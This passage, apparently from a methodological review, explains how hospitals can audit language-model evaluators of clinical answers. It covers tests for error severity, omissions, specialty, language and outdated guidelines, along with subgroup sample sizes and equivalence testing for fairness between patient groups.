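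Ansari, Fanous and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, asked models to flag biased responses one at a time. Experts had labeled 72 of 1,146 responses as biased, meaning they contained identity-based discrimination or false stereotypes. The table covers the 382 responses written by GPT-3.5, of which 30 were biased. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

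| Model | Unbiased responses correctly cleared | Flags that were right | Biased responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 32.4% | about 65% |
| o1-mini | 96.0% | 49.1% | about 46% |

Most of the flags were wrong because biased responses were rare. When only 8 percent are biased, even a small error rate on the other 92 percent can produce more false flags than true ones. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but reading answers one at a time still cannot reveal the disparities between patients that Pan's comparison found.

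### When the clinicians are wrong or disagree

The calculations above treat the clinicians' labels as correct. Suppose instead that they wrongly accept 200 of group B's 700 unacceptable answers, perhaps because they are used to seeing these patients receive worse care. They would then label 1,500 of the group's 2,000 answers acceptable. The effect on the evaluator's measured accuracy depends on whether the evaluator makes the same mistakes.

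| | True value | Evaluator also accepts all 200 | Evaluator's errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 96% | 89% |
| Specificity | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

An evaluator looks much better than it is if it shares the clinicians' bias, and worse than it is if it does not. Neither correction helps, because both reproduce the clinicians' verdicts. Either one would put group B at 75 percent whichever evaluator the hospital used, and would shrink the gap between the groups from 15 points to 5.

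*The Biased Oracle* (2025) compared a model's ratings of empathy with human ratings. Four members of the research team rated GPT-4o's responses to patients from several demographic groups. The paper raises the possibility that both the model and the human raters may have favored African women, in which case their agreement would have been a sign of shared bias. The model's ratings also differed more from the human ratings where the human raters disagreed with each other.

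Choi and colleagues show how to correct for clinicians' errors in principle. The clinicians' acceptance rate depends on their own sensitivity and specificity in the same way as the evaluator's does, so a second Rogan–Gladen step can recover θ. In the example, clinicians accept every acceptable answer and reject 500 of the 700 unacceptable ones, a specificity of 71.4 percent:

(0.75 + 0.714 − 1) / 0.714 = 0.65

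A single label per answer cannot show how often the clinicians are wrong, so a hospital also needs a smaller set of answers with more reliable labels. A panel could check each of these answers against current guidelines and the full record, and write down its reasons. The set must include every group, or the hospital will again be applying one group's error rates to another. Correcting the evaluator's own error rates also assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to the clinicians', which is false if they share a bias.

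Several cheaper steps reduce the problem. Auditors can hide the patient's race or insurance from the clinicians when it is irrelevant to the answer. They can recruit clinicians who regularly treat the group and speak its language. They can also add dangerous errors to sound answers, as in the identity-swap test, so that whether an answer is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though this tests only the kinds of error they add.

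The audit should also report disagreement between clinicians separately for each group. Suppose two clinicians both accept 78 percent of group A's answers and disagree on another 4 percent, while for group B they both accept 60 percent and disagree on 10 percent. If the clinicians are right when they agree, the true share of acceptable answers is between 78 and 82 percent for group A and between 60 and 70 percent for group B, depending on how a third clinician settles the disputes. The gap is therefore between 8 and 22 percentage points. If that range had included zero, the hospital would have needed to resolve the disputes before concluding whether the groups differ.

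Excluding answers that clinicians cannot judge could distort comparisons between patient groups. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main evaluator called 44 percent of 120 medical responses unsafe, while the majority of human raters called only 6.7 percent unsafe. In a further set of 90 responses, two clinicians agreed on 97.1 percent of those they could judge. But the researchers had dropped 21 of the 90 as cut off or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate number of these came from cases that two evaluators had both called unsafe. If one group's records are less complete, dropping such cases could remove the answers most likely to harm that group. Auditors should report how many answers they dropped from each group and recalculate the results twice, counting all the dropped answers first as acceptable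 and then as unacceptable.

Sometimes a written reference answer is wrong. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about patients' hospital records, used a simple keyword evaluator instead of a language model. When the researchers kept only the questions with correct reference answers, the evaluator's false-positive rate was 1.9 percent, so faulty references had caused most of its apparent errors. They had the largest effect on questions about patients' histories and changes over time. A group with more chronic illness would probably have more such questions, so the evaluator would seem less accurate for that group even if it made no more mistakes. Before attributing a gap to the evaluator, auditors should have a clinician recheck the reference answers behind its apparent errors, along with a random sample of the cases it seemed to get right.

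## Tests of severity, omissions, specialty, language and outdated guidelines

An evaluator can be equally accurate for every patient group and still be unsafe, because error rates give every mistake the same weight. An evaluator that wrongly accepts ten clumsily worded answers can have the same specificity as one that accepts ten answers recommending an overdose. Clinical tests show which mistakes an evaluator makes and under what conditions.

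| Dimension | Test material | Procedure | Measure | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Sound answers with planted errors, from trivial to life-threatening | Grade each answer with and without the error | Order and size of the score drops; severe errors accepted | A dangerous error barely lowers the score |
| Omissions | Sound notes with one required fact deleted | Grade both versions | Incomplete notes flagged, compared with complete notes flagged | The score stays the same |
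| Specialty | Cases labeled by specialists in each field | Use the same evaluator and prompt in every field | Sensitivity, specificity and agreement in each field | One set of criteria for every field |
| Language | Answers labeled by clinicians fluent in each language | Compare scores in each language | Average difference and agreement in each language | Good agreement in one language, poor in another |
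| Guidelines | Fixed cases with known correct grades | Regrade after a guideline or model change | Correct grades on affected and unaffected cases | The old grade persists |

### Severity

Suppose auditors start with a sound discharge letter for a 74-year-old man who takes 0.125 mg of digoxin a day for his heart and is allergic to penicillin. They make three faulty copies. One misspells "appointment", one omits the allergy, and one gives the digoxin dose as 1.25 mg, ten times too high. The table shows invented scores out of 10 from three evaluators. A letter passes if it scores 7 or more.

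| Letter | Well-calibrated evaluator | Drops too small | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Spelling mistake | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Missing allergy | 4.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Tenfold dose | 1.5 | 7.9 | 5.0 |

The evaluator in the third column ranks the errors correctly but still passes the overdose. The evaluator in the last column penalizes a spelling mistake more than a missing allergy. Before the test, clinicians should therefore decide how much each error must lower the score and which errors must always cause a failure.

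An average over many letters can hide dangerous misses. If the overdose lowers the score by 8 points in 75 letters and not at all in the other 25, the average drop is 6 points, but the evaluator has missed a quarter of the overdoses. Auditors should therefore report the share of severe errors the evaluator misses along with the average drop. To test whether it ranks errors by severity, they can count how often the more dangerous version of a letter scores lower, with ties counting as half. If the overdose scores lower than the spelling mistake in 88 of 100 letters, ties in 8 and scores higher in 4, the result is 92 percent.

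Clinicians need to rate the severity of each specific error, not just its type. For example, a misspelling could be dangerous if it turns hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. A written rubric makes such ratings more consistent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of language models rate the importance of facts in clinical notes. Agreement within pairs (kappa) was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one, although the two figures come from different models and sets of facts.

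Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran the closest thing to a full severity test. The evaluated systems were AI agents that looked up results and ordered drugs in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct records of their work and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Fixed rules, based on a US index of medication errors, assigned each error to one of four levels:

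- no plausible effect on the patient
- no harm, or a need for monitoring only
- temporary harm that needs treatment
- permanent harm, life support or death

A tenfold overdose belonged to the highest level and a tenfold underdose to the one below. No clinician reviewed the levels.

Six open-weight evaluators judged the sound and faulty records separately. When given the full record of each task, they flagged faulty versions 75 percentage points more often than sound ones. They were generally better at detecting the most severe errors, but only 12 errors were at the highest level, and nine of those were overdoses. MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine overdoses. The other five evaluators, including its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, missed none, so extra medical training had not made the evaluator safer. A simple rule-based program also caught every dose error, which suggests that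 hospitals should not rely on a language model alone for checks that ordinary software can do.

Some evaluators described an error and then dismissed it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had wrongly accepted a record. In nine, the evaluator's explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. Auditors should read a sample of explanations to learn whether the evaluator missed the error or misjudged its importance. A better prompt might correct the misjudgment without improving detection.

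The evaluator also needs enough information to find the error. When evaluators received only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 percent of sound records and could not tell them from faulty ones. A severity test should give the evaluator the same information it will have in use, because testing with the full record would overstate the safety of an evaluator that normally receives only the answer.

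Common measures of agreement can also miss poor calibration. In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a panel of evaluators scored conversations between patients and AI agents from 1 to 5. Its scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 79 to 93 percent of the time. But this measure would count it as agreement if clinicians gave a dangerous answer a 2 and the panel gave it a 3. *PatientAgentBench* also describes two hypothetical agents that both book an appointment correctly, though only one first checks how serious the symptoms are. It scores safety and triage separately from the booking, so that completing the task cannot make up for missing an emergency.

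### Severity in radiology reports

Radiology has the most developed methods for scoring severity, because researchers can compare an AI-written report with a radiologist's report finding by finding. Simply counting errors is misleading, because a report whose only error is missing a collapsed lung would score better than one with three harmless differences in wording.

*CRIMSON* (2026), which introduces its own scoring method, criticizes earlier methods for ignoring differences in severity or letting the language model judge them without guidelines from clinicians. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives the evaluator more explicit instructions to list the findings in both reports, match them, identify the discrepancies and classify each as clinically significant or insignificant. For example, "small left pleural effusion" and "trace pleural fluid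 on the left" count as a match because both describe a little fluid around the left lung.

The names of severity levels can mislead. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses three levels and reserves "critical" for contradictions within a report that destroy trust in it. Errors that change clinical decisions are merely "significant". A hospital that blocked only "critical" errors under this scheme could let a missed collapsed lung through.

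*RadMatch* (2026) uses Kendall's tau-b to compare several methods with radiologists' error counts. Tau-b is 1 when two sets of counts rank the reports identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The table shows the results for body CT scans.

| Errors counted | RadMatch | CRIMSON | Radiologists with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| All errors | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

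RadMatch agreed with radiologists on significant errors about as well as radiologists agreed with one another, but mainly because agreement among the radiologists was low. The radiologists agreed much better on the total number of errors than on the number of significant ones. A severity test based on such labels cannot be precise, which is a reason to include planted errors that are indisputably dangerous.

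### Omissions

Omissions are harder to detect than wrong statements because the note contains nothing to check. They are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in those audits.

To test for omissions, auditors start with a complete note, delete one required fact and grade both versions. Complete notes are hard to find. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so they first built lists of facts from the transcripts and repaired the notes. Deleting a fact is also hard because it may appear in several places. Half of the most critical facts appeared more than once. If an allergy is deleted from the allergy list but remains in the patient's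 history, the evaluator may reasonably conclude that the note mentions it. But a doctor who checks only the list could prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to, so auditors should test complete and partial deletions separately.

In their main comparison, Fox and colleagues tested evaluators on 293 notes with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. They measured how often an evaluator scored the faulty note below its sound version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance level. Eight evaluator designs, all using the same GPT model, reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best design did somewhat better when the missing fact was critical (0.68) than when it was minor (0.57).

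In practice, an evaluator sees one note without the correct version for comparison. The table shows results under this condition for two of the eight designs and for two methods that list the facts in the transcript and check each against the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% |
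| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact check in several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact-by-fact check in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first design flags more omissions than any other, but it also flags almost a third of complete notes, so an omission test must always include complete notes. The fact-by-fact methods are clearly better, though part of the single prompt's advantage may come from extra reasoning, which the first two designs were not allowed. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of commercial AI scribes, reports that the single prompt detected 58.9 percent of critical omissions. If 10 percent of a hospital's notes had an omission, only about 40 percent of the single prompt's flags would be correct.

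Fox and colleagues run a commercial evaluator and developed the fact-by-fact methods themselves, so independent replication would be valuable. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* provides some outside support, reporting that a panel of language models reliably matched experts when checking facts in clinical summaries. Checking whether a particular fact is present seems much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

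DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found similar problems in chatbot answers to patients. They tested three models, including GPT-5 Mini, with several grading rubrics on two sets of answers. The first set contained 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked each omission and rated its potential harm. The second contained 1,281 HealthBench answers to which GPT-4.1 had applied the physicians' criteria, so the reference labels came partly from a model.

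The researchers measured the chance that an evaluator ranks a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. It was between 0.49 and 0.56 on the first set and between 0.50 and 0.66 on the second, excluding one rubric that closely resembled the method used to create the HealthBench labels. To catch 90 percent of incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90 percent of all answers, so the evaluators would have saved them almost no work.

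Evaluators often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. When an evaluator and a clinician both judged an answer incomplete, the omissions they identified matched fully in only 24.6 percent of cases and were entirely different in 30.2 percent. One patient asked about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the evaluator flagged the lack of a list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. A program that revised the answer using the evaluator's comments would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed. An omission test should therefore count a detection only if the evaluator identifies the deleted fact.

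Adding graded examples to the prompt had mixed effects. With the simplest rubric, the evaluator showed no awareness of the omission in 77.0 percent of the incomplete answers it missed without examples, and in 49.9 percent with them. But the share in which it mentioned the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27.3 points. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 Mini classified the explanations. They suggest that a hospital should repeat the severity test after improving its evaluator's detection of omissions.

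### Specialty

A criterion that suits one specialty can be wrong in another. Advice to rest and wait may be acceptable for ordinary back pain in general practice, but an emergency department must also rule out pressure on the spinal cord. Li, Akhtar and colleagues note that studies usually apply a single rubric to every specialty. Only two of the 49 studies in their review compared specialties, and emergency medicine, pediatrics and surgery were underrepresented.

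For this test, specialists in each field label cases from that field, and the evaluator grades them all with the same prompt. Auditors then compare its sensitivity and specificity across fields. Kappa alone can be misleading because it also depends on the proportion of acceptable answers. Suppose an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent in two specialties. If 50 percent of answers are acceptable in one specialty and 95 percent in the other, its kappa is 0.80 in the first and 0.43 in the second.

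Good results in one field do not show that an evaluator will work elsewhere. The Mayo Clinic evaluator's high agreement with physicians was measured only on exchanges about care around surgery.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* tests evaluators on general medical knowledge in German, using questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Ten physicians supplied the reference labels, and all ten rated the same 200 questions. On those questions, the average kappa was 0.61 between pairs of physicians and 0.709 between each physician and the majority of the other nine. Against the full panel, the best evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694, and the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327.

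Overall agreement was strong, but this is little evidence of agreement within individual specialties. Judging by the list of authors, eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the questions covered medicine more broadly. Physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician did so for 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had the same option and never used it. A specialty test should therefore include questions outside the evaluator's intended use and count how often the evaluator declines to judge the answers. If it always gives a verdict, the hospital needs another way to send unfamiliar cases to a specialist.

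### Language

To isolate the effect of language, auditors can translate the same answers into several languages, have bilingual clinicians confirm that the medical content is unchanged, and check whether the evaluator's scores stay the same. They can also collect answers originally written in each language, which better reflect what patients will read, and compare the evaluator's scores with those of local clinicians.

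*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, took the second approach in three of them. Clinicians and an evaluator scored 45 answers per language from 1 to 5. The concordance coefficient in the last row is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical, and lower when they don't move together or when one set is consistently higher.

| | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' average score | 4.36 | 4.68 | 3.84 |
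| Evaluator's average score | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| Scores within one point | 88.9% | 64.4% | 95.6% |
| Concordance | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The evaluator's average was almost the same in every language, while the clinicians' averages differed by up to 0.84 points. The evaluator may have missed real differences in quality, or the Japanese clinicians may have rated more generously than the Thai ones. Having some bilingual clinicians rate answers in two languages would help separate these explanations. The samples are also small, since the 45 answers in each language came from only 15 questions.

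The answering models scored lowest in Swahili and Zulu, averaging 0.94 and 1.26 points below their English scores, but clinicians did not check the evaluator in either language. The answers were probably worse, but some of the gap could come from the evaluator. Agreement in Thai does not rule this out, because it would not have predicted the poor result in Japanese.

Translation quality can also affect scores. *HealMed* compared machine-translated questions and reference answers with versions that experts had revised. Answers scored lower with the revised versions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though the average differences were small. The evaluator may favor the literal wording of machine translation, or the models may have answered the revised questions worse.

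The mix of models that wrote the answers also matters. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari et al., 2026) tested whether evaluators could tell if a French medical answer meant the same as an expert's, and found that their agreement with experts varied substantially with the model that had written the answer. If auditors use answers from one chatbot in French and another in English, they could mistake a difference between chatbots for an effect of language. Training a small evaluator on 184 examples improved its agreement with experts and made that agreement depend less on which model wrote the answer, so a hospital may be able to correct a weak result without a large dataset.

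MedGemma 27B was one of the two best evaluators in the French study, but it missed almost half of the overdoses in Ghafouri's study and, when given detailed rules, most of the serious errors in the audit by Pakull and colleagues. Comparing the meaning of two answers is a different task from finding a dangerous error, so an evaluator that does the first well in French still needs to be tested on the second.

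### Outdated guidelines

An evaluator can become inaccurate when clinical guidelines change and it does not. Suppose a new guideline advises against a painkiller that doctors previously gave to patients with kidney disease. An evaluator that follows the old guideline will accept answers that recommend the drug and may reject answers that correctly avoid it. A model update can also change the evaluator's grades even when the guidelines have not changed.

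Outdated advice may be in the model's training data, the prompt or the reference answer. The grading prompt in *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, tells the evaluator to rely only on the expert's answer and "never rely on your own medical knowledge". This makes grading more consistent, but if the expert's answer is out of date, an evaluator that follows the instruction will mark down a correct answer. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend giving the evaluator current guidelines at grading time for uses that could affect patients. The hospital then has to keep those guidelines up to date.

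MedJUDGE recommends detecting such problems with sentinel cases, a fixed set with known correct grades that the evaluator regrades regularly. A deviation of more than 5 percent from the evaluator's baseline performance triggers an alert. Evaluators need quarterly recalibration for Tier B uses and continuous monitoring for Tier C uses.

A hospital also has to update the correct grades when a guideline changes. Suppose it has 100 sentinel cases, four of which involve the painkiller. The evaluator originally graded 95 correctly, including those four. The table shows how many the evaluator would appear to grade correctly after the change.

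| | Old reference labels | New reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator follows the old guideline | 95 | 91 |
| Evaluator follows the new guideline | 91 | 95 |

With the old labels, the outdated evaluator looks perfectly stable, and the one that adapted looks worse. Correcting the labels reveals that the outdated evaluator is now wrong in every affected case, but the four-point drop is too small to trigger the alert. Auditors should therefore report the affected cases separately and add new cases for each important guideline change.

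As in the order test, random variation alone can push the share of changed verdicts above a 5 percent limit. If an evaluator changes 5 percent of its verdicts on repeat runs, more than five verdicts in a 100-case test will change by chance about 38 percent of the time.

Quarterly checks alone are too infrequent, because a guideline that changes just after one check could lead to nearly three months of wrong grades. Hospitals should rerun the sentinel cases after every relevant guideline change and before every model update. If both happen together, auditors should first test the old model with the new guideline, then the new model with the same guideline. Otherwise they won't know which change caused a difference.

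### Why clinical and demographic tests must be crossed

MedJUDGE lists demographic bias and severity as separate tests. An evaluator could pass both and still miss severe errors in one group of patients. The table shows a hypothetical test with 1,000 notes, each with a planted severe error.

| Severe errors caught | Men | Women | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 96 of 100 (96%) | 72 of 100 (72%) | 84% |
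| Other complaints | 336 of 400 (84%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 87% |
| All complaints | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The evaluator catches the same share of severe errors for men and women, and does almost as well on chest pain as on other complaints. Only results broken down by both sex and complaint show that it misses 28 percent of severe errors in notes on women with chest pain, compared with 4 percent in notes on men with chest pain.

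An identity-swap test that uses only sound answers could also miss this. The evaluator might give a sound letter 9 points whether the patient is a man or a woman, but when the dose in the letter is multiplied by ten, give it 2 points for the man and 6 for the woman. Auditors need to compare the drops in score, which here are 7 points for the man and 3 for the woman.

The number of combinations grows even faster than in an identity-swap test. Four levels of severity, two kinds of error (wrong statements and omissions), five specialties, three languages, two sexes and four racial groups make 960 cells:

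4 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 960

Testing ten cases per cell would require 9,600 cases, and ten is too few to estimate a cell's error rate reliably. Regrading the cases after a guideline change would double the number of gradings.

Software testers often reduce such grids by choosing combinations so that every pair of values appears together at least once. Here that would take at least 20 combinations, because there are 20 pairs of specialty and racial group. But a design that covers only pairs could miss the chest pain problem, which involves three factors (the severity of the error, the complaint and the patient's sex). Clinicians therefore need to name the most dangerous combinations in advance. Auditors can test these more easily with planted errors, because they can put the same overdose into every suitable note on a woman with chest pain instead of waiting for the evaluated system to make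 that mistake.

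## How many cases a subgroup needs

An evaluator can get a perfect score in a small subgroup and still have a high error rate. Suppose auditors plant a severe error in each of 20 discharge letters for Spanish-speaking patients, and the evaluator rejects all 20. An evaluator that misses one in ten severe errors would also get a perfect score about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an exact limit for this situation, which also arises when a small drug trial records no side effects. If the true miss rate is π, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

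upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The last column uses the "rule of three" from drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups by age or sex. To show that the evaluator misses fewer than 5 percent of severe errors in Spanish-language letters, an auditor therefore needs at least 59 such letters, however many English ones the audit includes.

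Planning for exactly 59 cases is risky, because a single miss pushes the bound above 5 percent. The auditor then needs 93 cases to bring it back below 5 percent, or 124 if there are two misses. Even an evaluator with a true miss rate of 2 percent, well inside the limit, would have only a 30 percent chance of completing 59 cases without a miss.

The cases must also be independent. The 1,285 exchanges at the Mayo Clinic, for example, averaged about 11.5 per patient. If verdicts on the same patient had a correlation of 0.1, the exchanges would carry about as much information as roughly 630 independent ones (1,285 / [1 + 10.5 × 0.1]).

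The common formula for a confidence interval, given earlier, fails in small groups. With no misses in 20 cases, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such large-sample intervals when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred cases. It also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, perform poorly. It recommends Bayesian intervals or classical methods designed for small samples, such as the Wilson interval. For the 33 out-of-remit cases at the Mayo Clinic, the Wilson interval runs from 69 to 93 percent, compared with 73 to 97 percent under the common formula.

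### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of fairness

Suppose the evaluator rejects 180 of 200 unacceptable answers for English speakers (90 percent) and 32 of 40 for Spanish speakers (80 percent). It misses unacceptable answers twice as often for Spanish speakers, but the difference is not statistically significant (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07). The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −3 to 23 percentage points, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy and with a gap of 20 points. Even if the true rates were 90 and 80 percent, samples of this size would produce a significant difference less than half the time.

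Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, as the title of a BMJ note by Altman and Bland (1995) puts it. It is still easy to confuse the two with language-model graders. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of models that grade second-language learners, found nine studies that compared groups of learners. Most had small samples, and several groups, including dialect speakers, did not appear in any of the nine. The review treats the results as limited evidence and does not take them to show that the graders are fair.

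Very large studies can have the same problem. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) started with 50,000 women, but only 723 of those analysed had cancer. Of 29 subgroups, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers. The researchers saw no notable differences between AI-assisted and ordinary reading in any subgroup. But for the 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI, with an interval from −14.3 to 0. The researchers had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss overall, and this interval is compatible with a loss almost three times as large. They acknowledge that small groups limit their conclusions.

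A good overall figure gives little protection either. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of radiology products, of which only 77 gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's performance in it. They calculate the lowest performance that an overall figure could conceal:

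lowest possible subgroup rate = 1 − (1 − overall rate) / subgroup's share of the cases

If overall sensitivity is 84 percent, sensitivity for a group that makes up 47 percent of the cases could be as low as 66 percent. The same formula applies to an evaluator. The Mayo Clinic evaluator rejected 90.2 percent of unacceptable answers. If one group of patients had received a tenth of those answers, the evaluator could have rejected as few as 2 percent of the unacceptable answers that group received. A result that extreme is unlikely, but the overall figure does not rule it out.

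### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that two groups are equal and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that they differ by too much, so a small sample can no longer pass for fairness. It has four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, clinicians and auditors set the equivalence margin.
2. Auditors test whether the data rule out that the evaluator is worse for the smaller group by the margin or more.
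3. They test whether the data rule out that it is better for that group by the margin or more.
4. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5 percent level.

Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. It is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error rate at one end.

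Suppose the margin for specificity is 5 percentage points either way. The evaluator rejects 360 of 400 unacceptable answers for English speakers, or 90 percent. It rejects 89 percent of unacceptable answers for Spanish speakers, and the audit includes either 300 or 100 of those answers.

| | 300 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | −1 point | −1 point |
| Standard error | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
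| Test against a gap of −5 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.12 |
| Test against a gap of +5 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.04 |
| 90% interval | −4.9 to 2.9 | −6.7 to 4.7 |
| Conclusion | Equivalent | Inconclusive |

An ordinary test would show no significant difference in either column. Only the equivalence test distinguishes the audit that has shown the groups are close from the one with too few cases to tell.

Both kinds of test can also succeed at once. A 90 percent interval from −4 to −1 excludes zero and lies inside the margin, so the evaluator is slightly worse for Spanish speakers, by an amount the hospital has declared acceptable. An audit should therefore report the interval as well as the conclusion.

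The choice of test depends partly on what the auditor has to prove. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) suggest that external auditors test for unfairness, while internal auditors may prefer to reverse the hypotheses so that they can conclude that a model is fair. A hospital that wants to deploy an evaluator is in the internal auditor's position.

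### How many cases an equivalence test needs

MedJUDGE's table of safety tests gives little help with planning. For demographic bias, Li, Akhtar and colleagues list "equivalent clinical cases with varied demographic identifiers" but don't give a number of cases or a margin.

The most useful figures come from *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, by another team at the Mayo Clinic (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026). They calculated how many patients a study needs to show that a diagnostic or predictive model works equally well in two groups. They divide the model's performance in the disadvantaged group by its performance in the other group, and treat ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as equivalent. By default, they assume that a quarter of patients belong to the disadvantaged group, a quarter have the disease, and the model's sensitivity (here, the share of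 sick patients it identifies) and specificity are both 75 percent. They also assume that the model truly performs identically in both groups. The table shows the total number of patients needed for an 80 percent chance of concluding that sensitivity is equivalent.

| Assumption varied | Value | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group's share | 10% | 2,600 |
| | 25% | 1,200 |
| | 50% | 900 |
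| Patients with the disease | 1% | 30,700 |
| | 10% | 3,100 |
| | 25% | 1,200 |
| | 50% | 600 |

The totals in the lower half differ by a factor of 50, but each includes roughly 77 sick patients in the disadvantaged group and 230 in the other. When the disease is rare, most patients add nothing to an estimate of sensitivity. A lung-cancer study that Watson and colleagues use as an example had 1,465 patients, but only about 22 had both Asian ancestry and the mutation the model was supposed to detect. The study had high power to show equivalence for specificity but low power for sensitivity.

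These calculations also apply to pass-or-fail evaluators, because they too sort cases into two classes. Unacceptable answers take the place of sick patients, so the figures for a diagnostic model's sensitivity apply to an evaluator's specificity. If 1 percent of a chatbot's answers contain a severe error, an audit of randomly sampled answers would need about 30,700 of them under the same assumptions. These figures are somewhat optimistic for evaluators, because clinicians' verdicts on an answer are less certain than a biopsy result.

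A hospital may prefer a margin in percentage points. The next table applies the standard formula to two groups of equal size, assuming a true specificity of 90 percent in both and an 80 percent chance of concluding equivalence.

| Margin | Unacceptable answers per group | Total answers per group if 10% are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 155 | 1,550 |
| ±5 points | 617 | 6,170 |
| ±3 points | 1,713 | 17,130 |

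Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. The number also depends heavily on the assumption that the groups perform identically. If the true specificity were 90 percent in one group and 88 percent in the other, a difference well inside a 5-point margin, each group would need about 1,340 unacceptable answers instead of 617.

Identity-swap tests need fewer cases because the evaluator grades the same answer twice. Suppose it accepts 75 percent of answers and 9 percent of verdicts change, equally often in each direction. Showing that the acceptance rates are within 5 points of each other takes about 310 pairs. Comparing unrelated answers would take about 1,285 from each group.

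Auditors also have to decide in advance which measures matter most, because an evaluator with the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups will usually still differ between them on other measures. Watson and colleagues describe a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 75 percent in both groups, where the disease affects 25 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. The share of positive results that are correct is then 50 percent in the first group and 56 percent in the second. This gap is within the margin, but it reduces the chance of concluding equivalence from 80 to 41 percent. For an evaluator, the corresponding measure is the share of its rejections that are justified, which will be higher for a group in which more of the answers are unacceptable.

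### Why the choice of measure and margin matters

Watson and colleagues found that an equivalence test needs nine times as many patients when researchers express the result as a false negative rate rather than as sensitivity, even though one is 100 percent minus the other. The table uses their default assumptions, including a sensitivity of 75 percent in the privileged group.

| Ratio that must lie between 0.80 and 1.25 | Sensitivity allowed in the disadvantaged group | Patients needed |
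|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60–94% | 1,230 |
| False negative rate | 69–80% | 11,067 |
| Odds of detection | 71–79% | 19,672 |

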